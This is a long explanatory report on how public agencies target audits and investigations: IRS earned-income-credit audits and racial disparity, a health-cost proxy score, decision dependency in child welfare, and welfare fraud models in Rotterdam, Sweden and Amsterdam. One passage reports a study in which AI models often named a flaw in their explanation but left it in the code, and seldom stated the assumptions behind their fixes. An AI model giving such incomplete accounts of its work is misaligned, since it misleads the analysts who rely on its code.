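For the simulations, the researchers treated the EITC claimants in the random sample as the whole population and selected 1.45% of them, the share that the IRS audited. They tried two targets, wrongly claimed credits and all unpaid tax. The second includes the first as well as tax on undeclared income. For each target they made one list from the true amounts, which no agency can know in advance, and another from the predictions of a model that they trained on much the same information as the IRS has.

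| Basis for selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All unpaid tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |

A model that predicts wrongly claimed credits selects Black and non-Black claimants at almost the same rates as the IRS did. The details of the IRS's system are confidential, but according to public documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who do not qualify for these credits. When the target is all unpaid tax, the model selects non-Black claimants nearly four times as often as Black claimants. Switching between these targets would therefore change which group is selected more often, but it would not remove the racial disparity.

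The lists differ because the two targets favour different kinds of error. Wrongly claimed dependants appeared in 80% of the returns with the largest credit errors, but in only 27% of those with the most unpaid tax. Understated business income appeared in 27% and 86% respectively. Some self-employed people have high incomes but declare so little that they appear to qualify for the EITC. A wrongly claimed credit can cost the government no more than the maximum credit, but the tax lost on undeclared income has no such limit, so these people come first when returns are ranked by unpaid tax.

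About 1% of Black claimants had a business understatement in the largest tenth, compared with 2% of other claimants. But 27% of Black claimants had claimed a dependant whom the rules exclude, compared with 16% of the rest. Elzayn and colleagues do not try to explain this difference in full, but they point to lower marriage rates among Black Americans, since someone who helps to support an unmarried partner's child often cannot claim that child. Congress wrote those rules, and they affect who is audited when the selection target is based on credit errors.

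An agency also has to decide whether to rank returns by the chance of an error or by its likely size. The researchers trained other models to predict whether an error came to at least $100. This produced a smaller racial gap than predicting the amount when the target was wrongly claimed credits, but shifted audits towards Black claimants when the target was all unpaid tax. Other thresholds showed no consistent pattern. Choosing between chance and size can change who faces an audit, but it does not appear to account for the gap in the IRS's own selection.

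The IRS has tended to judge its audit software by how likely a return is to contain an error. GAO reports that the main measure for the Dependent Database is the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without a correction. By that measure, a correction of $50 counts as much as one of $5,000. In a pilot of a new scoring model, the IRS measured revenue instead. GAO also found that some of the Dependent Database's risk scores differ by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001.

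### Mistakes in prediction

Imperfect prediction widens the gap under both targets. When the researchers selected returns by true credit errors, the audit rate was 1.08 percentage points higher for Black claimants. When they used predicted errors, it was 1.75 points higher. When they selected by all unpaid tax, the rate for Black claimants was 0.89 points lower with true amounts and 1.26 points lower with predicted amounts.

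Missing data are probably one reason the credit model does this. The IRS uses birth certificates to check that a claimant is related to a child, and the father's details were missing for 54% of the children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37% on other returns. That makes it harder for the software to tell eligible Black fathers from ineligible ones.

Elzayn and colleagues also retrained their credit model without six important variables whose values differed markedly by race. The new model performed about as well at the usual audit rate and had a substantially smaller racial gap. They caution that the IRS might not get the same result by dropping those six. In France, dropping lone parenthood left lone parents' share of the top 5% unchanged. Whether such a change works therefore seems to depend on what the remaining variables can stand in for.

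### What an audit costs

The IRS has a practical reason to look for credit errors. An EITC audit costs it about $23 in staff time if the return has no substantial business income and about $370 if it does. If the IRS did the same number of audits but targeted all unpaid tax, the share of business returns among them would rise from 3% to 93%. The average audit would then cost about $310 more (up from about $33 to $345) and find about $4,200 more in unpaid tax (up from $5,952 to $10,164).

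Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the extra money would far exceed the extra cost. That is a good argument for a larger IRS budget, but it is weaker if the budget stays fixed. On these averages, the IRS finds five or six times as much per dollar of staff time under the credit target. The difference could shrink if the IRS made fewer audits and reserved them for the very largest debts, and the IRS does not collect every dollar it finds. Even so, an agency that cannot hire examiners has a strong financial reason to keep sending cheap letters. The researchers accept that a switch would probably mean fewer EITC audits at first, and suggest the IRS could eventually check more business claims by post.

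The $23 also excludes the cost to the claimant, whose refund the IRS may freeze until the audit ends. Audits cost the IRS least when the claimant never responds and the IRS denies the credit. Families that do not respond may still have been eligible, and non-response is more common among Black taxpayers.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agency's goals, its data and the number of people it can reach are all choices, and that the agency should weigh them together. The IRS's case supports this argument. One kind of audit costs 16 times as much as the other, so when the IRS chooses its target, it also decides how many people to audit.

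Politics also played a part. In 1997 the Clinton administration and House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the EITC in exchange for stricter enforcement. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) adds that the IRS's budget fell by more than 22% between 2010 and 2021, and that senior staff who could handle complex audits left faster than the examiners who work on EITC cases. Reports of improper payments also led Congress and official watchdogs to press for more EITC audits. But no law requires the IRS to prioritise wrongly claimed credits over other unpaid tax.

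The IRS also blamed dishonest tax preparers, who file returns for a fee and may inflate the refund. It estimated that Black people were 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of the claimants who used high-risk preparers. That ratio of 1.3 is far below the ratio of about three in audits. Elzayn and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for how people prepared their returns. The committee could not verify the IRS's explanation.

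### What the IRS has changed

The IRS accepted the main findings. In May 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency was evaluating a change of target, which he described as "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims". In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) announced that it would make substantially fewer postal audits of the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and was piloting two new ways to select EITC cases.

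Reducing the number of EITC audits will shrink the overall gap even if the IRS keeps selecting claimants the same way. Suppose the IRS halved these audits, to 1.50% of Black claimants and 0.52% of other claimants. The gap would fall from 1.96 percentage points to 0.98, but the IRS would still audit Black claimants at about three times the rate of other claimants.

In 2025 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, confirmed that the IRS had cut the number of audits. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, the IRS was testing two new selection models but had no results yet, and it still had to define its process for reducing the racial disparity.

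The agency has since shrunk, losing a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026). Reuters, in *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* (2026), put the loss of enforcement staff at roughly 5,000, with a similar cut to come. It also reported that the IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than the year before and that its enforcement revenue fell by 5%. Treasury officials replied that this revenue had risen by 12% in the first five months of the next fiscal year.

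Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reported in September that audits still fall mainly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers. The estimated rate of improper payments in refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*. Congress therefore has a reason to demand more audits of credits, and the IRS, having lost staff, has a reason to prefer cheap ones. The IRS promised in 2023 to publish the results of its pilots, but neither those results nor any newer audit rates by race appear to be public.

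### Spending in place of illness

The IRS's target, wrongly claimed credits, was at least what the agency wanted to find. A proxy target stands in for what an agency wants to know. American health systems, for example, used a score in which health spending stood in for health need. The score helped them choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra support to people with complex needs. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

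Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that this assumption failed. According to Zhang and Coston, the score appeared to predict costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on patients in group A, but only $1,500 on patients in group B, who find it harder to see a doctor. A care programme takes everyone who costs at least $6,000 a year. A patient in group A qualifies with three illnesses, while a patient in group B needs four.

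| | Patients with three illnesses | Patients with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 20 |
| Group B | 20 | 20 |

If the programme ranks by spending, it takes all 80 patients from group A and 20 from group B. If it ranks by number of illnesses, the 40 people with four or more come first, and three-quarters of the 80 people with three fill the other 60 places. Group A then gets 65 places and group B gets 35. Testing the model against its own target would not reveal the problem, because its predictions of spending could be perfect.

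A proxy can rank people correctly without equalling the real outcome. Spending would have ranked the patients correctly if the health system had spent $1,500 per illness on everybody. The ranking goes wrong when the proxy understates the outcome more for one group than for another, and the agency can discover this only by collecting some data on the outcome it cares about. Those data may have a milder form of the same weakness, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file and a count of illnesses may understate their need.

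The care programmes aimed to reach the patients with the greatest need, and spending was a poor guide to that need, so better measurement could largely settle the argument over the care score. In tax audits, the IRS can measure both targets, and even with better measurement it would still have to decide which kind of underpayment matters more.

Researchers who study targets now often cite the 2019 study, including Elzayn and colleagues, who cite it as related work. Researchers also still use its data. Zhang and Coston, for example, gave AI assistants a healthcare task based on a synthetic version of the records. The outcome in that task is still cost, which they acknowledge is an imperfect proxy for need.

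### When earlier help changes the record

Zhang and Coston were testing for another problem, which they call decision dependency. It occurs when past interventions change the outcomes that an agency later uses as labels. One example was the training course that lowered some jobseekers' recorded risk of unemployment. In child welfare, the same effect can reverse a ranking.

Suppose a child-protection hotline has received 100 reports about each of two kinds of family. Staff investigated 80 of the first kind and 20 of the second. For the first kind, the services that follow an investigation work well, so only 10% of the investigated families were the subject of another report within six months, compared with 50% of the rest. For the second kind the figure was 30% either way. The records then show:

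- First kind: (80 × 0.10) + (20 × 0.50) = 18 further reports per 100 families
- Second kind: 30 further reports per 100 families

A model trained on all the records will rate the second kind of family as riskier. But if the hotline does nothing, the first kind has the higher risk, 50% compared with 30%. Staff who followed the model would withdraw help from the families that help benefits most.

Zhang and Coston write X for the recorded facts of a case, Y for the recorded outcome and T for whether there was an intervention (1 for yes, 0 for no). An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under past staff decisions. The hotline needs E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome without an intervention. One remedy is to train only on the cases where T = 0. Another is to weight each of those cases by 1 / p₀(X), where p₀(X) is the share of similar cases without an intervention. In the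 first kind of family that share is 20%, so each case counts five times, and the 10 further reports among the 20 families count as 50 per 100 families.

Both remedies rest on two assumptions. Every kind of case must include some people who received no intervention. And among people with the same recorded facts, the staff's choice must be unrelated to how those people would have fared without help. The second assumption is hard to meet. A hotline worker may have investigated a family because the caller sounded frightened, which the data doesn't include. The families left alone would then be safer than investigated families with the same recorded facts, and a model trained on the families left alone would underestimate the risk to the others.

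This problem largely does not affect tax audits, because the error on a return exists before an auditor opens it. But it does affect care programmes, because extra care can lower a patient's later costs and make the patient look healthier. Even if a model corrected for that, cost would still be a poor measure of need. Child-welfare models also use a further report as a proxy for harm that nobody observes directly.

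The newer AI models seldom dealt with decision dependency in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks without guidance, but almost always did so with full instructions. A much smaller hint was also enough for the newer models. When the request explained in ordinary language how interventions affect outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, they wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses, while the older models did so in just over half.

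Many responses without guidance described the problem but left it in the code. This happened in 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses. In 63 of these 86 cases, the explanation included a warning that the code did not estimate outcomes without an intervention. An analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would not learn of the flaw.

Results also varied a lot between models and tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced 24 of the 34 suitable child-welfare responses. The newer models did far better on the employment task, and Zhang and Coston suspect this is because the task's data are well known in research on the effects of job training. Models would not have that advantage with a benefits agency's own records.

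The test has some limits. Zhang and Coston had another AI model score the code and did not run it, though one of them checked 105 of the newer models' responses by hand and disagreed with the scoring model's verdict on the code only once. The child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic.

Suitable code can still give a wrong answer if its assumptions are false, and the models seldom mentioned those assumptions. When told to train only on people without an intervention, the newer models named an assumption in 21% of the responses with suitable code, and the older models in 2%. The analyst therefore has to find out, probably by asking the staff, whether they knew things about past cases that were never recorded in the database.

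## Rotterdam's model trained on past investigations

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients with a model trained on the city's own past investigations. Unlike CNAF, which drew its training files at random, Rotterdam had picked many of its cases for a reason, such as an anonymous tip, so the scores depended partly on whom the city had suspected before.

Outsiders know this because the city gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED the model and the code that built it. None of the dozens of other cities they contacted did the same. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how they analysed the model for a series of articles in 2023. The city withheld the training data for privacy reasons, then accidentally disclosed it in the code behind some charts, without the labels that record what each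 investigation found.

### How the model ranked recipients

The consulting firm Accenture helped the city build the model, which used 315 variables, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationship history and command of Dutch. The training data covered about 12,700 people the city had investigated.

The model is a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and each path through the questions ends in a number. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each. The software builds the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects mistakes left by the earlier ones. Suppose the first 100 trees give some group a risk of 40%, but inspectors found problems in 60% of its members' cases. The next tree will tend to use questions that single out these people, and will raise their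 scores a little. To score a recipient, the software adds up the numbers from all 500 trees and rescales the total to between 0 and 1.

In CNAF's logistic regression, having a child over 19 multiplies every household's odds by the same factor. In a model built from trees, the same fact can raise one person's score a lot and another's hardly at all, which makes it harder to describe what any one variable does.

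The city ranked about 30,000 recipients by score and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of those at the top. In its own tests it treated the top 10% as high-risk, and the journalists did the same. Some people only had to provide documents such as bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits, during which investigators reportedly searched through laundry. Small errors led to reduced benefits and large repayment demands, and some people lost their benefits altogether.

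The model performed poorly. In internal documents, the city rated it only 50% better than random selection. Random checks found something wrong in about 21% of cases, so about 32% of the cases the model selected would have something wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at a performance chart for the journalists, called the results "essentially random guessing", which is too harsh if the city's own figure is right.

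### Selective labels and skewed samples

Selective labels can create a difference between groups that does not exist. Suppose a city has two groups of 2,000 recipients with the same error rate, but investigates one group four times as often:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| True error rate | 5% | 5% |
| People investigated | 400 | 100 |
| Errors found | 20 | 5 |
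| Errors found, as a share of the whole group | 1% | 0.25% |
| Errors found, as a share of investigations | 5% | 5% |

If the city records everyone it did not investigate as error-free, group A will look four times as risky as group B. A model trained on these records will direct more checks to A. If the city then moves 50 checks from B to A, inspectors will find about 22 errors in A and two or three in B, and A will look about nine times as risky.

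Rotterdam avoided this fault because it trained the model only on people it had investigated. In the example, that gives the correct rate of 5% for both groups. But this approach works only if the people investigated in each group resemble the rest of that group. Rotterdam selected some people at random, some after anonymous tips and others in themed campaigns, which might cover, for example, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

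Braun and colleagues point out that such a mixture can mislead a model even if nobody intends to discriminate. Say 20% of both women and men have an irregularity in their file, tips are right half the time, and the city investigates 100 people of each sex:

- Women: 80 after tips and 20 at random, which finds 40 + 4 = 44 irregularities
- Men: 20 after tips and 80 at random, which finds 10 + 16 = 26 irregularities

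The model would learn that women are much riskier than men, although the true rates are equal.

Nobody outside the city knows why it investigated each person, so the size of this effect in Rotterdam is uncertain. But the training data were certainly unrepresentative. About half of the people in them had an irregularity, compared with 21% in random checks. If this excess were the same for every group, all the scores would be too high but the ranking would stay much the same. The ranking becomes inaccurate when tips or campaigns affect some groups more than others.

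The city also retrained the model every year on data that included people the model had selected, so earlier rankings influenced later ones. The city could have trained it on random checks alone, though that would have left fewer cases to train on.

### Fifty-two people under 27

Age influenced the scores nearly three times as much as the next most influential variable. When the journalists changed only people's ages, the average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559, and younger people scored higher. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample of the same size.

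The margin of error for a percentage is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. If half of the 52 had an irregularity, the margin would be about 14 percentage points, so the true share for people like them could plausibly be between 36% and 64%. With 880 people, the margin would be about 3 points.

The groups become even smaller when a model combines variables. The 52 may have included only a handful of young mothers with poor Dutch, and a model with 500 trees can easily treat a coincidence among so few people as a pattern.

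### Caseworkers' opinions and vague labels

A caseworker's opinion could also affect a score. The variables included comments on a recipient's appearance and attitude, and estimates of how soon the person would find work. WIRED's story, which the Pulitzer Center republished, illustrates this with Sara, an invented single mother whose caseworker has noted that her "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle are unsuitable for job application". That note has no obvious connection to whether she reports her income correctly.

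Caseworkers filled in comment fields such as "attitude" less often for people with poor Dutch, and a missing comment slightly raised the score of one of the journalists' test profiles. Another variable recorded the recipient's language with one of 265 codes. Many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and they were over-represented among the high scores.

The labels were "yes fraud" and "no fraud", but they covered much more than fraud. Recipients must report changes in their finances or living situation. The city told the journalists that it wanted to discover such changes quickly so that people would not receive too much or too little for long. Someone who fails to report a change may be lying or may have misunderstood a letter. The 21% is therefore a rate of irregularities, and the rate of deliberate fraud could be far lower. If people with poor Dutch make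 more mistakes on forms, a model trained on these labels will rate them as fraud risks even if they are honest.

### Tests on invented profiles

Without the labels, the journalists could not check whether the scores were right, so they tested how the scores changed when a person's details changed. For sex, they made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in the scores was due to sex.

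In this test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. When the journalists changed all the variables that measure Dutch proficiency, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch.

Parents in the actual data were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the excess came from facts associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the actual data, but almost 0.02 higher when the journalists changed only sex. Other differences between women and men therefore partly hid the effect of sex.

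The largest gap came from combining characteristics. A migrant mother's profile was more than five times as likely to be in the high-risk group as a single Dutch man's. This is closer to a worst case than a typical one, because the journalists built their profiles partly from characteristics that had raised scores in the single-variable tests. Some of the invented people may also be implausible, such as a parent over 60 with a young child. Most results were similar when the journalists used synthetic data, though they tested only the version of the model from 2020 and 2021.

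The profile tests prove that sex, parenthood and language affected the scores, but they can't show whether the scores were wrong. Suppose the model selects 125 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men. The test results would fit either of two outcomes. If inspectors find irregularities in 50 of the women's files and 40 of the men's, the selection is equally reliable for both, at 40%. If they find 40 in each group, 85 women have been investigated needlessly, compared with 60 men.

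Even if the language variables made the model more accurate, that might not justify using them, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination based on origin.

### The city's response

The city's Court of Audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had criticised the model two years before the articles appeared. In *gekleurde technologie* (2021), it warned that low literacy could act as a stand-in variable and lead to biased results. It found that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and that recipients could not tell what part the model had played in their selection. The city also did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods, but it accepted all six recommendations. According to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, Rotterdam said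 that it examined variables critically for usefulness and discrimination, and that it was improving its records of these checks.

Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021. The city told the journalists that internal assessments had found bias that it could not eliminate, even after changing the variables four times. It also confirmed that it had never used its own code for testing whether the model selected too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status, so the internal assessments presumably used another method.

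The city accepted the journalists' overall findings. It agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, but noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. In 2023 it was working on a new model but would not share the details. The Court of Audit later examined the city's algorithms again. According to Gemeente.nu, its second report, *Kleur bekennen*, was considerably milder than the first.

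### Random checks in Sweden

In Sweden, journalists had the outcome data that they lacked in Rotterdam. The national social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to check. This benefit pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child. The agency also checked some claims at random. It refused to release the results, but its supervisory body, ISF, disclosed its own copy. The data cover 6,129 people whose claims the agency checked in 2017, 1,047 of them selected at random and 5,082 by the model.

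Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* uses the random checks to estimate how many people in each group had made no mistake. Each group's false positive rate is the share of these people whom the model flagged.

About 978,000 people applied that year, and men made up 44% of the random sample, so about 430,000 applicants were men. Suppose random checks found mistakes in 20% of men's claims. Then about 344,000 men would have made no mistake, and if the model flagged 1,000 of them, the false positive rate for men would be about 0.29%.

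The journalists found large differences between groups:

| Groups compared | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Without and with a university degree | over 3.3 | over 3 |
| Income below and above the median | almost 3 | over 3 |

The evidence of unfairness is clearest for women. They made no more mistakes than men in the random checks, but the model selected them more often, and its selections of women were slightly less likely to be right than its selections of men.

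In the other three comparisons, each group fares worse on one of the two kinds of error. When the model selected someone with a foreign background, it was 1.2 times as likely to be right as when it selected someone with a Swedish background. But people with a foreign background who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged. Both can be true when one group makes more mistakes. Even so, people with a foreign background, without a degree or on low incomes made up a larger share of the model's selections than of the mistakes in the random sample. The model therefore exaggerated any differences between the groups, much as CNAF's ranking does with lone parents.

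These ratios concern a small risk, since the model selected only about five in every 1,000 applicants. The random sample is also small, but it has little effect on the false positive rates. If the true share of men with mistakes were 24% instead of 20%, the number without a mistake would fall by only 5%. The finding that women make no more mistakes than men is less certain, because it compares two small groups directly.

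The journalists could not explain the differences, because the agency kept the model's variables secret. They also could not examine women with a foreign background separately, because they could not combine characteristics in the data.

### The agency's objections

Försäkringskassan did not dispute the journalists' calculations. It argued that being wrongly selected is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It had already said, in a statement in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, that people entitled to a benefit would receive it whether or not the system had flagged them. It also maintained that the model was more accurate than random selection.

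The first argument is weak. The agency has an ordinary investigation and one for suspected intent, and it sent the highest-scoring claims straight to the second. A parent who had made no mistake could therefore start out as a fraud suspect. The agency also had a procedure to test whether its models treated groups equally, but would not explain why it needed one if an investigation does no harm.

That procedure is lenient. It first compares a group's share of the model's selections with its share of the random sample. The group fails only if the first share is at least double or at most half the second, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points. Since men were 44% of the random sample, the model could select 77 women for every 23 men and still pass. If a group fails, a second test compares its share of the selections with its share of the mistakes the model found. If these differ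 by more than 10 points, the agency's legal department decides whether to use the model anyway.

When the journalists applied the procedure to the 2017 data, only education failed the first test, and every group passed the second. A model will usually pass the second test if its selections are about equally reliable for every group, even if it selects some groups much more often than others.

The agency defended its secrecy by pointing to fraud, but its estimate of fraud had the same weakness as Rotterdam's labels. In a random sample, caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of applications. The agency counted every application with two or more such days as fraud, although nobody had investigated intent. By that definition, almost a quarter of the faulty applications were fraudulent. If the minimum had been four days, the share would have been just over 6%.

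Few of the agency's suspicions ended in a conviction. In 2022, it investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Fraud is hard to prove, so these numbers understate it, but they give little support to the agency's estimate.

### After the Swedish model

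The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) records that Försäkringskassan replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no plans to resume. IMY closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful.

The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It also expected to manage without the model because employers now report staff absences. The agency can use these records to check whether a parent was at work on a day they claimed the benefit for, so it has less need to predict who is likely to make a mistake. It was still developing the new checks in June 2026, according to Försäkringskassan's *Rätt från början och en återbetalningsverksamhet i balans*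 (2026). The agency also reported that the share of faulty claims had fallen after information campaigns warned parents of extra checks.

The agency still uses risk profiles for other benefits. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) describes one for sick pay, used to find people whose employer also paid them for the same period. The agency says it assesses AI systems for discrimination before using them wherever there is a risk of it, and that the AI Act's ban on social scoring limits the data it can use for risk profiles.

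Officials can also treat groups differently without a model. *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a review of seven agencies by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, concludes that they seldom look for ethnic discrimination in their decisions on their own initiative. Försäkringskassan, one of the seven, has occasionally compared its refusal rates for people born in Sweden and people born abroad, but has not used the results to look for discrimination. The agency did find that caseworkers tended to assume that people with foreign-sounding names did not speak Swedish, and wrote to them instead of phoning, which could make their cases take longer.

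## Amsterdam's choice of which errors to equalise

Rotterdam never ran the code it had for testing its welfare model for bias. Amsterdam spent years testing a similar model, Smart Check, and decided in advance that the model would count as fair if applicants from different groups ran the same risk of a needless investigation. The original model failed this test on past applications. It passed after the city adjusted the training data, but failed again in a live pilot in the summer of 2023, this time disadvantaging different groups. The city abandoned the model that November.

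Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model with unusual help from the city. Data protection law barred Amsterdam from handing over applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals for each group, which the journalists had to trust. The city also could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results, though the differences did not change the main findings.

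### How Smart Check chose applications

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted Smart Check to do this first review so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

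Amsterdam also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes this as the main aim, ahead of catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and to save €2.4 million a year.

The model used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided variables likely to stand in for them, such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each variable. The curve for addresses shows how much having one, two or three addresses raises or lowers the score, and the model adds up the amounts from all the curves. Like Rotterdam's model, it is built from many small decision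 trees, but each tree uses only one variable or occasionally a pair, so staff can see what raised a particular score.

Applications with a score above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer would check whether the application deserved an investigation, another would investigate, and an employee of a different department would make the decision. Caseworkers could still refer applications that the model had not flagged.

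The model's target was whether an application was "investigation worthy", which is much vaguer than CNAF's target of €600 over six months. The label recorded only whether staff thought an investigation had been warranted, which the city admitted they could interpret differently. It did not record fraud or a sum of money. The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations, so the model had the same problem of selective labels as Rotterdam's.

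### Four measures of the same errors

Lighthouse Reports published several error rates for the original model, which together imply the following breakdown of each group:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, investigation worthy | 20.9% | 35.4% |
| Flagged, nothing to investigate | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Not flagged, investigation worthy | 26.1% | 24.3% |
| Not flagged, nothing to investigate | 39.3% | 22.6% |

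From these four numbers, one can calculate at least four measures of fairness. Each divides one count of people by another:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | everyone flagged / whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged / whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged / everyone with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
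| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged / everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants do worse on the false discovery rate. When the model flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 33% for a non-Dutch applicant. So a critic could accurately accuse the model of bias against either group, depending on the measure. The Swedish parental benefit model showed a similar pattern for people with a foreign background.

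Flagging the same share of each group protects groups that resent being checked more often than others, whether or not the checks are justified. This would matter to a neighbourhood where everybody knows someone who has had a home visit. An equal false positive rate protects honest applicants, who want the same chance of being left alone whatever their group.

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly. If it is equal across groups, investigators have no reason to treat a flag as stronger evidence against someone in one group than someone in another. The city also has an interest in keeping the rate low, because its investigators then waste less time.

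### The city's reasons

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, and that each group should bear this harm in proportion to its size. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it thought focused too much on the efficiency of the model's predictions and too little on the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), written by the City of Amsterdam for its staff, contains a University of Chicago decision tree for choices like this one. Staff first decide whether fairness should concern who is selected or who suffers from errors, then whether they trust the labels, and then whether the intervention helps people or may hurt them. If it may hurt them, the last question is whose risk of error matters most. The answer "everyone" leads to the false positive share, "people who face the intervention" to the false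 discovery rate, and "people who should not face it" to the false positive rate.

The handbook also gives a practical reason to use the false positive share. Because of selective labels, a city that investigates only the applicants it flags cannot calculate a false positive rate. The false positive share requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group. It is unclear whether this influenced the choice for Smart Check. The question about labels should have been harder for the city to answer, since it had conceded that "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. If staff do not trust the labels, the handbook suggests testing instead whether changing a sensitive trait would change the model's decision.

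The false positive share can be misleading when one group has more true cases than another. If 90 of the 100 applicants in a group have made serious errors and a model flags everybody, the false positive share is only 10%. This is lower than the 13.7% for Dutch applicants, even though the model has wrongly flagged all of the 10 applicants who had made no serious errors.

Another team in the same city, made up of data scientists at the City of Amsterdam, chose the false positive rate instead for a model that helped to prioritise reports of illegal holiday rentals. The team explained in a blog post that if neighbours report two residents and neither has broken the rules, both should have the same chance of being investigated. It accepted a ratio between two groups' false positive rates of between 0.8 and 1.25.

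Smart Check's original ratio was 43.88 / 25.86, or 1.70. Even a version that perfectly met the city's own definition would probably have failed the rental team's test. If 15% of each group were wrongly flagged, dividing by the share of each group with nothing to investigate would give a false positive rate of 15 / 53, or 28%, for Dutch applicants and 15 / 40.3, or 37%, for non-Dutch applicants. Honest non-Dutch applicants would still be about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged, and that ratio would be the same if the share wrongly flagged in both groups were higher or lower than 15%.

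### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The conflict arises because the base rates differ. In the published figures, about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were investigation worthy. Let p be the base rate, TPR the share of true cases that the model flags, FPR the false positive rate and FDR the false discovery rate.

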